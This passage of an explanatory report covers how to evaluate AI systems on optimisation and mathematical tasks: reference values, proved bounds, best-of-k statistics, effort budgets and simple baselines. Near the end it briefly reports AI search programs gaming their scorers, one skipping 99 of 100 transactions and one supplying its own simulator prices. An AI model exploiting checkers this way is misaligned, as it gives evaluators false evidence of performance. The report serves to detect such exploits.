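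FrontierCO has the same unevenness within a single benchmark. Feng and colleagues took most of their references from the literature and competition leaderboards. Where they found none or only outdated ones, they ran a leading solver for up to two hours. A gap of 0 therefore means matching the result of years of competition on some instances and of up to two hours of computing on others.

An evaluator should publish the raw value with the reference, its source and its date, which takes almost no extra work. For example, the evaluator could write "21 vehicles, distance 54,000; best known 21 vehicles, distance 56,608 (CVRPLib, 19 November 2026)". Readers can then replace the reference with a newer one and recalculate the gap. If the evaluator had published only "4.6% better than the best-known solution", readers could not have corrected the figure after 24 November without finding out which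 record it referred to.

### Human solutions as references

FrontierCS scores most of its computer science problems from 0, for a trivial solution, to 100, for a human expert's solution. In one problem, a program must fill a bag with the most valuable combination of 12 kinds of treasure without exceeding limits on mass and volume. GPT-5 scored 74 on this problem, where a simple greedy rule defines 0 and an improved version of a contest winner's program defines 100.

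Such a score can make very different solutions look similar. In another problem, the goal is to find the smallest square map on which certain pairs of countries, and no others, share a border. For five countries, a human expert produced a map of 7 by 7 cells and GPT-5 produced one of 15 by 15. GPT-5's map covers more than four times the area, but it would earn about two-thirds of the points, because the score falls to 0 only when the side reaches six cells per country, or 30 cells in this case.

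FrontierCS usually caps the score at 100, so a program that beats the expert gets no extra credit. It makes an exception for a classic open problem, packing unit squares into the smallest possible larger square. Matching the best human packing earns 95 points, which leaves five for improvements. The scale is still coarse near the record. For ten squares, the best human packing has a side of 3.707, but any packing with a side of up to about 3.73 also earns 95 points. Where improvement is possible, mathematicians might consider it a notable result to close a tenth of the gap between the record and the theoretical minimum, but doing so would add only about half a point.

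The reference for this problem is also weaker on larger instances. For more than 100 squares, Mang and colleagues construct it by combining four copies of a smaller packing. With 140 squares, this gives a side of 12, which is no better than an ordinary grid. The published formula awards the grid both 95 points for matching the reference and 0 points for not improving on the naive packing.

The same score can mean different things on different problems. Matching the reference earns 100 points on the treasure problem, 95 on square packing, and 80 on a security problem where the goal is a short file that triggers a software fault. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a program can get it by breaking a constraint or by producing a valid solution worse than the trivial one. Mang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, on the algorithmic problems and found that most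 of its working programs did worse than the trivial solution. Evaluators could distinguish these two failures by also reporting the share of invalid programs.

In the first results, from December 2025, the best of nine models averaged 29 points on the algorithmic problems and human experts averaged 95. Each model had to submit a program without running it, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their code. Mang and colleagues plan to strengthen the references as models catch up. This keeps the benchmark difficult but changes what a score means. On a problem where the trivial solution is worth 1,000 and the reference 2,000, a solution worth 1,900 scores 90. If a better reference is worth 2,200, the same solution scores 75. The set of problems also changes. *Frontier-CS*, which describes a later version, lists 238 problems instead of the original 156. Anyone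 reporting a FrontierCS score therefore needs to give the benchmark's version or a date.

CO-Bench doesn't cap its scores, so a solution that improves on the reference can score above 1. However, a score of 1.02 could mean either that the system has set a new record or that the reference is out of date. Confirming a record requires comparing the solution with the current best known one.

### Ranking against human contestants

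A contest can supply hundreds of human solutions for comparison instead of one. ALE-Bench consists of 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, a Japanese series in which about 1,000 people per contest compete to write the best program for an optimisation task. Some contests last about four hours and others one or two weeks. Imajuku and colleagues run a system's program on the original hidden test cases, work out where its score would have ranked in the contest, and convert that rank into a "performance" value. The conversion resembles the Elo chess rating system, and values typically range from 0 to 3,500.

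A rank shows how hard a score is to reach, which a raw score can't. It also puts problems with different units on a common scale.

However, the way contests combine ranks can overstate an AI system's ability. Imajuku and colleagues gave o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, four hours to refine its program for each problem. AtCoder's rating formula put it in the top 11.8% of active users, but by average performance it was only in the top 22.3%. The formula is meant to encourage people to enter contests and take risks, so it rewards excellent results and does little to penalise poor ones. The model reached a performance of at least 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings did so 56.2% of the time. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating AI systems by their average performance and the distribution of their results.

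The model also did better on problems from short contests (an average of 1,677) than on problems from long ones (1,307). It could write and test more than 100 programs in four hours, which no person could do. In a contest lasting weeks, people have time to find more sophisticated methods.

Sakana AI, which developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, has also entered an agent in live contests. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. On 14 December 2025, the agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. The task was to plan the production of apple-making machines, and of machines that make those machines. According to Sakana AI, the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the attempt cost about $1,300.

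The rank doesn't show how close the result was. *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 848,373,282 points for ALE-Agent and 847,674,723 for the best human, a difference of about 0.08%. The five best people were within 0.3% of one another. Differences this small can each change a rank by a full place, but a firm choosing a production plan might not care about them.

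Winning an optimisation contest also doesn't mean that a solution is the best possible. Wizwand lists a slightly higher score for another AI system, TTT-Discover, from January 2026, after the contest had ended. AtCoder's algorithm contests are different because their problems have correct answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 finals, which is the maximum.

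A rank also depends on who entered and how much time they had. An OpenAI agent came second at AtCoder's world championship in the summer of 2025, and second place against invited top players may well be harder than first place in an open contest. One victory is also little evidence of consistency. Even with the December win, ALE-Agent's results corresponded to 66th place among active users. Contestants often beat the winning score with more time after the contest, so "better than every human" on an ALE-Bench problem means better than the entrants managed before the deadline.

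Reading the winning program can reveal more than its rank does. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem that ALE-Agent won, had expected it to be difficult for language models. Nochide examined the logs and found that the agent had tried a vast number of approaches and arrived at a clever search method the organisers had not anticipated. Nochide thought humans were still better at the initial, greedy part of the solution. An evaluator can publish the program and an expert's reading of it alongside the rank, raw score and margin.

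## Reporting bounds on the unknown optimum

Alongside a solution's value, an evaluator can report a proved bound on how much better any solution could be. The bound stays true even if someone later finds a better solution, whereas a comparison with the best-known solution can become outdated.

### Solving an easier problem

Researchers usually obtain a bound by relaxation, which means dropping one or more constraints and solving the easier problem exactly. Every solution that was feasible before is still feasible, so the easier problem's optimum is at least as good as the original problem's. In a minimisation problem, the easier problem's optimum is therefore a lower bound on the original's.

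In the delivery example, the shortest plan is 40 km. Dropping the limit of three parcels per van gives an easier problem. The vans must still reach D, 8 km east of the depot, and E, 8 km north, and come back, so they drive at least 16 km east and west and 16 km north and south, or 32 km in total. The 32 km loop with a single van, which broke the parcel limit, is now feasible, so it is the optimum of the easier problem. No feasible plan for the original problem can therefore be shorter than 32 km. This improves on the 30 km bound that came from averaging distances.

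This bound is still 8 km from the optimum. Branch-and-bound solvers, exact methods that split plans into groups, can close such a gap. Suppose a solver starts with the published 42 km plan and splits the 90 feasible plans by whether D shares a van with E or F.

In 63 of the plans, one van goes 8 km east and 8 km north, so it drives at least 32 km. The other van has three customers, so it must visit someone other than A and B. Everyone else lives at least 9 km from the depot, so this van drives at least 18 km. The total is at least 50 km, so the solver can discard all 63 plans without examining them.

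In the other 27 plans, E and F share the van that doesn't serve D. That van must go 2 km east and 8 km north, which takes 20 km with the return. D's van must go 8 km east and 2 km north, which also takes 20 km, so the total is at least 40 km. When the solver finds a 40 km plan in this group, it has proved that plan optimal. The best plan found has gone from 42 km to 40 km, and the bound has risen from 32 km to 40 km.

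### The Held–Karp bound

Held and Karp published a much tighter relaxation for the travelling salesman problem in 1970. *Estimating the Held-Karp lower bound for the geometric TSP* (Valenzuela and Jones, 1995) explains how to compute it. The method replaces tours with looser networks called 1-trees. To build the shortest 1-tree, a program sets one city aside, connects the others with the shortest loop-free network, and then joins the city it set aside to that network by the city's two shortest roads. A tour is a 1-tree in which every city has exactly two roads, so the shortest 1-tree can't be longer than the shortest tour.

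In a small example, a central town is 2 km from each of three villages, and the villages are 3 km from each other. Every tour uses two roads of each length, so it is 10 km long. To compute the bound, we leave out one village and find the shortest network that connects the town with the other two, which is 4 km long. We then add the two shortest roads from the village left out, which are 2 km and 3 km, for a bound of 9 km. The bound is 1 km too low because the 1-tree uses all three of the town's roads, while a tour can use only two of them.

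Held and Karp correct this by adding 1 km to every road that touches the town, so that all the roads in the example count as 3 km. The shortest 1-tree is now 12 km long. Every tour uses two roads at the town, so the change makes every tour 2 km longer. Subtracting those 2 km gives a new bound of 10 km, which equals the optimum.

In general, let πᵢ be the toll at city i and dᵢ the number of roads that a 1-tree T has there. The bound for a given set of tolls is

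w(π) = min over all T of [length of T + Σ πᵢ(dᵢ − 2)],

and the Held–Karp bound is the largest value of w(π) that any tolls can produce. A program looks for it by repeatedly raising the toll at cities with more than two roads and lowering it at cities with only one. Every set of tolls gives a valid bound, so a program that stops early gets a weaker result but not a false one.

The Held–Karp bound is at least two-thirds of the optimum if no direct road is longer than a detour. In practice it is much closer. Valenzuela and Jones cite experiments on random planar instances with many thousands of cities, in which the bound was on average within 0.8% of the optimum. According to Johnson, the solver Concorde can compute the bound exactly for a million cities.

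Solvers can close the remaining gap by restoring constraints or by splitting the tours into groups. *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems* (1998) describes how Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson attacked a 49-city problem. Their first relaxation allowed fractions of a road and required only that the roads used at each city add up to two. They then tightened it with rules against separate small loops.

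### Reading the gap

For very large random instances in a unit square, Johnson puts the Held–Karp bound at about 0.7080√n, where n is the number of cities. With a million cities, the bound is 708.0. A tour of length 748 is 5.65% longer, so it is at most about 5.65% above optimal. The true excess is 5.0%, so the bound slightly overstates it. The old estimate of 0.765√n made the same tour look better than optimal.

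A proof about a particular tour needs the bound for that instance, not the average for instances of its size. Comparing the tour with that bound also removes most of the variation caused by where the cities happen to lie. When they are close together, the optimum and the bound both fall, and Johnson reports that the difference between the two varies only about a tenth as much as the optimum itself.

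A loose bound is much harder to interpret. The optimal 40 km delivery plan is 25% above its 32 km bound. Suppose that six other customers live on a straight street through the depot, 2, 5 and 8 km from it on each side. The vans must reach both ends and return, so the bound is again 32 km. A dispatcher sends one van to the two farthest customers in the east and the nearest in the west, and the other van to the remaining three. Each drives 20 km, so this plan is also 40 km long and 25% above its bound. But one van for each side of the depot would take only 32 km. The gap is therefore the same for an optimal plan as for one that is 25% too long.

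*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same uncertainty in a published industrial problem. In this instance, waterund36, the goal is to find the cheapest water network that satisfies certain rules about flow and contamination. Researchers already had a network that cost 662.807, but the listed lower bound was 655.544, so a saving of up to 1.1% seemed possible. Épi, an AI research agent, raised the bound to within about 0.00001 of the known cost. This showed that the network was already almost optimal and that nearly all of the gap had come from the weak bound.

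Épi's proof assumes that a network cheaper than the new bound exists, then derives limits on the network's flows in exact fractions until two limits contradict each other. Anyone can check the steps without trusting the agent or knowing how long it searched.

### What a bound adds to a record

The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page reports results for a travelling salesman instance with 1,904,711 places on Earth. Yuichi Nagata found the best reported tour in October 2025, which is 7,515,755,912 metres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. Concorde had established a lower bound of 7,512,218,268 metres in 2007, so Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471%, or about 3,538 km, longer than optimal.

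The history of a record is an unreliable guide to the room for improvement, but a reader without the bound might rely on it. Between October 2011 and June 2020, the World TSP record fell by only 7,604 metres. In February 2021, two results within ten days lowered it by 14,628 metres. The mathematician Henry Cohn told Quanta Magazine (2025) that progress on a famous sphere problem had stagnated, but not "because we were converging on the truth".

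A small gap to a bound is much better evidence that a task is saturated, meaning that no large improvements remain. If several AI systems all come within 0.05% of the bound on an instance, the evaluator should move to a harder one. Small gaps can be proved even for very large instances. In 2020 Cook and Helsgaun found a tour of more than two million stars and proved it to be within 0.00074% of the shortest, according to the University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020).

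Some instances have a known tour but no lower bound. The University of Waterloo's *LRB744710* log, for an instance with 744,710 cities, lists record tours going back to 2002 but gives no lower bound. The best tour is 0.056% shorter than the first, and the log doesn't indicate how much shorter a tour could be.

### Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions

For many of the mathematical construction tasks that researchers give to AI, the optimum has known lower and upper bounds. One example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, as anyone can check with coins, and 12 in three. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

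The aim here is to maximise, so the two sides swap roles. An arrangement of spheres proves a lower bound on the kissing number, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. In 11 dimensions the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 2025. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, recount that AI agents then raised it to 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform where they could build on one another's submissions. The current table in Cohn and Li (2024), *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, has 604 as the lower bound and 868 as the upper one:

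| Dimension | Best arrangement | Upper bound | Arrangement as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 100% |
| 10 | 510 | 553 | 92% |
| 11 | 604 | 868 | 70% |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 52% |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 100% |

AI systems have closed 12 of the 276 units between 592 and 868, or about 4%. The other 96% doesn't measure how much work remains, because the true number could be 604. In that case no better arrangement exists, and only an improved upper bound could show this. The percentages also don't show that the arrangement in 10 dimensions is better than the one in 17, because the upper bound in 17 dimensions may be looser.

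Even so, the upper bound shows how much improvement on the record has not been ruled out. Wang and colleagues explain that HorizonMath ranks record-beating constructions by their relative improvement on the published record. By that rule, going from 592 to 593 is a gain of 0.17%, and going from 592 to 604 is a gain of 2.0%. Readers need the upper bound of 868 to know that nobody has ruled out an improvement of more than 40% on the current record. Yang and colleagues, whose system raised the lower bounds in 19 other dimensions, compare each new value only with the previous record. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) adds a column of upper bounds, which is the better practice.

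AI made progress on lower bounds first, partly because they are easier to check. A program can verify an arrangement of 604 spheres by comparing every pair, but an upper bound must hold for every possible arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues note that they had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to establish strong upper bounds.

AI systems now improve both lower and upper bounds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included new upper bounds for packings of spheres and for related arrangements of points on a sphere, with proofs in Lean. According to Laarhoven's *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2026), OpenAI's result lowers the upper bound on the kissing number in n dimensions from roughly 2^(0.4009n), which dates from 1978, to roughly 2^(0.3966n) for large n. In 1,000 dimensions the difference is a factor of about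 20. These formulas describe growth in very high dimensions, so they don't lower the upper bound of 868.

A new bound is valid no matter who came up with the argument, but credit matters if the evaluator treats the bound as evidence of originality. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller objects that the packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

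An evaluator can also ask a system to tighten the bounds and score the width of the interval between them. Huang and colleagues did this for a constant that governs how many ways there are to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. Épi improved both bounds and made the interval about 84 times narrower, so the constant is now known to lie between 1.94400102233 and 1.94400102627. Because either bound can improve, a report should date both. Otherwise a reader may credit a system with a narrower interval that came from somebody else's better bound.

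### Limits for research tasks

For some research tasks, an impossibility theorem can serve as a bound. The MAX-4-CUT problem is to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Épi strengthened a theorem about how closely a fast algorithm can approach the optimum. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 98.64% of the optimum on every network. If an AI agent announces a fast algorithm with a 99% guarantee, the evaluator should look for a mistake. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so an algorithm could still reach 99.9% on all the networks a particular firm has.

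An impossibility theorem may also limit a method rather than a problem. The Cohn–Elkies method produces upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space. Huang and colleagues report a proof by Épi that in dimensions 10 and 11, the best bound this method can give is higher than a known upper bound. An agent refining the method in those dimensions will plateau above the true density, and the evaluator can attribute the plateau to the method instead of the agent.

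Prediction tasks may have a noise floor, an error that no model can avoid. Suppose an agent builds a model to predict a laboratory measurement, and repeats of the same measurement vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even a model that predicts the true quantity exactly has an expected squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. A model that scores 0.10 on a large test is therefore close to the limit. However, the 0.3 is an estimate. If the laboratory always repeats the measurement on one sample, the repeats share any impurity in that sample, and the true floor is higher. On a small test, a model may also score below the floor by luck.

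Physical limits are firmer, but they often depend on how the system does the work. Suppose the task is to make a language model run faster on an ordinary processor. The model's parameters occupy 4 GB, and the memory can deliver 50 GB a second. A program that reads every parameter once for each word needs at least 0.08 seconds per word, so it can't produce more than 12.5 words a second. An agent could exceed this limit by storing the parameters less precisely in 1 GB, which raises the limit to 50 words a second, or by producing several words each time it reads the parameters. The evaluator should state which of these methods the rules allow, because each gives a different limit.

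Most research tasks have no useful bound. Nobody can prove a limit on how important a theorem could be, how clear an explanation could be or how much a new research direction could yield. Even a measure with a maximum may not provide a useful bound. The best system on AI4AI-Bench averaged 0.250 out of 1. Since nobody knows whether any training algorithm could reach 1 within the time limit, the 0.250 could reflect weak agents or an unreachable maximum.

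When no useful upper limit is known, the evaluator should say so and report the raw result beside the best earlier one and its date. The best result so far is only a lower limit on what is achievable, much as a test score is for a system's ability. It also helps to decide in advance the smallest improvement that will count. Huang and colleagues call this a "gain floor" and derive it from the units of the objective and from gains that routine processing could produce. If the objective is measured in whole numbers, for example, the floor can be one.

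Two systems can also be compared directly, without reference values. Huang and colleagues did this on 30 operations research tasks because some of the reference values, which came from a commercial solver, were weak. A lightweight version of Épi had a higher total benchmark score than OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 53.96 against 51.21, mainly because Épi's programs were faster. When the researchers compared only solution quality, Codex was better on 61 instances and Épi on 18, with 40 ties.

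## Controlling effort, luck and weak baselines

A score or a gap between scores can mislead if one system had a hundred attempts and the other had one, because the better result may come only from the extra attempts. Readers also need to know how well a simple method would have done on the same task. If an elaborate system only matches it, the extra complexity has not improved the result.

### The best of several runs

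Many search methods involve chance, so two runs on the same instance usually give different results. Suppose five runs score 60, 62, 65, 70 and 90. Their mean is 69.4, but a paper might report only the 90. Johnson objects to tables that list the best result found. A best result comes from the tail of a distribution, so other researchers are less likely to reproduce it than the average. The running time reported with it also usually covers only one run, rather than all the runs it took to get that result.

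Users may reasonably run a method several times and keep the best result. Johnson advises treating "perform k runs and take the best" as a single algorithm and reporting its expected result and the total compute for all k runs. Given 30 runs, it is better to estimate the expected best of three from all of them at once than to split them into ten groups of three and average each group's best score. Using all the runs at once also works for other values of k.

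Sort the N scores from lowest to highest, and imagine drawing k of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The probability that all k draws come from the i lowest scores is (i/N)^k, and the probability that they all come from the i − 1 lowest is ((i − 1)/N)^k. The difference,

(i/N)^k − ((i − 1)/N)^k,

is the probability that the i-th lowest score is the best of the k draws. For the five scores above and k = 3, the probabilities are:

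| Score | Probability of being the best of three |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8% |
| 62 | 5.6% |
| 65 | 15.2% |
| 70 | 29.6% |
| 90 | 48.8% |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the products gives an expected best score of about 78.5. A developer could therefore raise a system's reported score from 69.4 to 78.5 without improving the system.

This estimate tends to be a little low, because the same run can come up twice. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over all sets of k different runs, which gives 81.5 here. Neither figure is reliable with only five runs. If the best run had scored 72 instead of 90, the first estimate would have been 69.7.

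### When more attempts help

Repetition has an even larger effect on tasks that a system either solves or fails. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the system made at a problem it solved, but announcements of AI proofs often leave this out.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the 2% applies to every problem. A system could also average 2% over 100 problems by always solving the same two and never solving the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by reporting the success rate on each problem.

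Somebody also has to find the one success among the failures. Lean can easily pick a valid proof out of 100 submissions. If the proofs are in prose, a mathematician may have to read all 100, so the 87% is much less useful.

More attempts also give a system more chances to find a fault in the checker. Oved and colleagues ran three AlphaEvolve-style search strategies 40 times each on several tasks. One task was to schedule 100 transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The best program from one strategy, AdaEvolve, scored about four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled a single transaction and skipped the other 99. Only two of the 40 runs did this, so an evaluator who ran the strategy once would probably have missed the fault, and one who reported the best of 40 runs would have published an invalid score as a record.

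### Comparing systems on the same instances

Some instances are harder than others, which can hide a real difference between two methods. Johnson recommends running every method on the same instances and averaging the differences.

Suppose two methods' tour lengths each vary between instances with a standard deviation of 10. Their lengths on the same instance have a correlation of 0.95, because scattered customers need a long tour whichever method plans it. If the methods run on separate instances, the difference between two results has a variance of 10² + 10² = 200. If they run on the same instance, the variance is 200 − 2 × 0.95 × 100 = 10. A paired comparison therefore needs only a twentieth as many instances per method to be equally precise.

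Pairing removes the effect of the instances but not the luck of each run. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models on 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. Each model started from the same programs and had 100 iterations in OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. GPT-5.4's average rank was 5.68 in its first run and 3.54 in a second run under the same rules. The second result moved it from the lower part of the table to first place, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63.

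The published ranking uses GPT-5.4's second run and reports no second run for the other eight models. Even if there was a good reason to repeat the test, only GPT-5.4 got a second chance at a lucky result. Running every model twice and averaging the results would have been fairer.

### Why an hour is a poor budget

Many researchers try to make comparisons fair by giving every method the same running time. Johnson argues that "run the code for an hour" doesn't define an algorithm, because the result depends on the computer and the quality of the code. Suppose one heuristic quickly finds a plan 5% longer than the reference and then stalls, while another needs two hours to get within 1%. After an hour, the first is ahead. On a computer ten times as fast, the second gets within 1% in 12 minutes and wins.

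Johnson recommends stopping each method after a fixed count of some operation, such as the number of neighbouring solutions searched, and reporting both the time and the solution quality at that count. Other researchers can then reproduce the quality and see how much the time differs on their own computers. A contest that needs a time limit can adjust it for each computer's speed, as measured by a standard program. The adjustment is rough, and early data from one contest suggested that adjusted times could still be off by a factor of two.

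An hour of work is even less well defined for an AI agent. The language model usually runs on its provider's computers, whose speed varies with demand, and an agent can make many calls in parallel. ALE-Agent, for example, made thousands of model calls in its four-hour contest.

### Tokens, money or evaluations

Researchers who test AlphaEvolve-style systems usually count proposals, the candidate programs that the language model writes. This resembles Johnson's fixed count, but some proposals take much more computation than others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of 600 runs to count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A proposal used about 23,000 tokens on average under OpenEvolve and 34,000 under AdaEvolve. An independent sample, for which the model sees only the task description, used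 between 4,000 and 6,000.

The difference arises because an evolutionary system shows the model earlier programs, and the amount it shows grows during the run. A budget of 24 million tokens is enough for roughly 1,040 OpenEvolve proposals, 710 AdaEvolve proposals or 4,800 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. A comparison that allows 1,000 of each therefore gives evolution several times as many tokens as simple sampling. Counting model calls doesn't solve the problem either, because calls also differ in length.

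Tokens are a good unit of effort when all the methods use the same model. They are less comparable between models, because a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and models divide text into tokens differently. Token counts also leave out the computing used to run any programs an agent writes. An agent might write a short program that searches for a week on a thousand processors.

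A dollar figure can cover both kinds of cost and is what a firm wants to know, but prices change. If an evaluator reports only that a run cost $20, it is hard to compare that run with one done a year later. If the evaluator also publishes the token counts and computing time, readers can apply current prices.

Limiting the number of evaluations makes sense when testing candidates is the expensive part, as in a chemistry laboratory that can run only 30 experiments. But this limit doesn't count the computation used to choose each experiment, so a system that uses a million tokens per choice would look as efficient as a system that uses a thousand.

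No single unit of effort works for every use. The evaluator can limit whichever resource will be scarce in practice and record how much of the others is used, which takes almost no extra work because the logs usually contain those figures already.

### Final answers and progress over time

Even with a fixed budget, the final solution is only part of the result. A dispatcher who may have to send out the vans at any moment also cares how soon a good plan is available. The primal integral measures this. If p(t) is the gap between the reference and the best solution found by time t, the primal integral over a period of length T is

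P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt,

the area under the curve of the gap over time. Dividing by T gives the average gap during the run. The evaluator also has to set a value for the period before the first feasible solution, often 100%.

Suppose two solvers start with the same plan, which is 10% longer than the reference, and each runs for an hour. Solver A cuts the gap to 2% after six minutes and never improves again. Solver B makes no progress for 48 minutes and then cuts the gap to 1%.

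| | Final gap | Average gap over the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2% | (6 × 10% + 54 × 2%) / 60 = 2.8% |
| Solver B | 1% | (48 × 10% + 12 × 1%) / 60 = 8.2% |

B has the better final answer, but A has the better average over the hour. The dispatcher should prefer A, while a mathematician trying to break a record should prefer B. Which solver has the better average depends on when the evaluator stops measuring. If both solvers kept running without further improvements, B's average would overtake A's after 384 minutes. AutoResearchExam uses the same type of measure for research agents, averaging their hidden-test reward.

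DIMACS (2022), a research centre at Rutgers University, published the vehicle routing results of its 12th Implementation Challenge, which used a version of the primal integral. In the first phase, teams ran their solvers on their own computers and entered a registered speed rating for each machine. The eight finalists then installed their solvers on the organisers' machines.

The organisers fixed the reference values in December 2021 and kept them for the whole contest, even if somebody found a better solution. This mattered because one team improved five best-known solutions in February 2022. A fixed reference may be slightly out of date, but every team is scored against the same values.

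The results of the final phase also show that the average integral didn't decide the winner:

| Solver | Points | Average primal integral | Median primal integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHCSolver | 643 | 0.0526 | 0.0208 |
| MDM-HGS | 622 | 0.0673 | 0.0166 |
| AILS-II | 536 | 0.0343 | 0.0153 |

AILS-II had the lowest average and median but finished third, because solvers earned points for their rank on each instance, whatever the margin.

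### Rankings that change with the budget

Two systems can also change rank as the budget grows. In RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

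The agents of 2024 are long out of date, so those ratios don't apply to current systems. In newer tests, the budget still affects rankings. In ALE-Bench (2025), o4-mini-high did better against human contestants on problems from short contests than on problems from long ones. Oved and colleagues found that the rankings of AI search strategies can also change with the budget. One of their tasks was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. With one run, AdaEvolve averaged 0.0304 and a strategy called EvoX averaged 0.0296, but with the best of 40 runs, EvoX was slightly ahead, by 0.0352 to 0.0350.

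They saw a larger change on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, where EvoX rose from last place with one run to first with 40. But their later audit found that the top EvoX program had exploited the simulator by supplying its own prices for the connections, so at least part of that rise came from the exploit.

An evaluator with a fixed number of steps also has to choose between one long search and many short ones. *Frontier-Eng* includes an experiment on ten tasks with a total of 256 steps, in which a score of 1 is the best result in the experiment:

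| Searches | Steps in each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

The researchers conclude that depth matters more than width. The table supports this for very short searches, but four searches did almost as well as one.

In their searches of 500 steps, the chance of an improvement at step t fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, and the median search had seven improvements. This pattern by itself isn't evidence that the system learned from earlier attempts, because independent random guesses would produce it too. The last of t equally promising guesses has a 1/t chance of being the best so far, so 500 guesses would set a new best about 6.8 times on average. The table is better evidence of learning, because dividing the 256 steps differently wouldn't matter if the guesses were independent.

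Oved and colleagues compared ways of dividing 800 proposals among separate runs on three computing tasks. The best division ranged from four runs of about 200 proposals to 36 runs of 22. They stopped every run at 200 proposals, so their results don't rule out that a single run of 800 would do better. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and task did best with runs of nearly the maximum length. In others, shorter runs were better, and AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 proposals on the transaction task. Evaluators can't assume that one division suits every system, so reporting results for several divisions is safer.

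### AlphaEvolve against simple sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple alternatives to code evolution on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. In random sampling, a language model writes many programs from scratch and the evaluator keeps the best one. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score.

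AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI, where Risi works. Each method had $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Against AlphaEvolve's published results, the counts were two and four. Four of the problems show how much the results varied:

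| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The kissing number is an important exception, where both simple methods scored far below AlphaEvolve's 593, perhaps because the models tended to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger than $20, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal cost. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is at equal cost, but it uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time.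 Another run could easily change the count of six out of nine.

The prompt can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem contains expert hints, including advice to use a standard optimisation package. It reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task. If only one system gets the hints, the comparison partly measures the expertise of the person who wrote them.

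Oved and colleagues compared evolution with random sampling at equal token cost and removed programs that exploited the scorers. Across 15 combinations of strategy and task, evolution led by at most 5% on 11 and was very slightly behind on one. It led by 23–28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. On one task, removing the exploiting programs mattered more than equalizing token cost, and AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold advantage fell to 2%.

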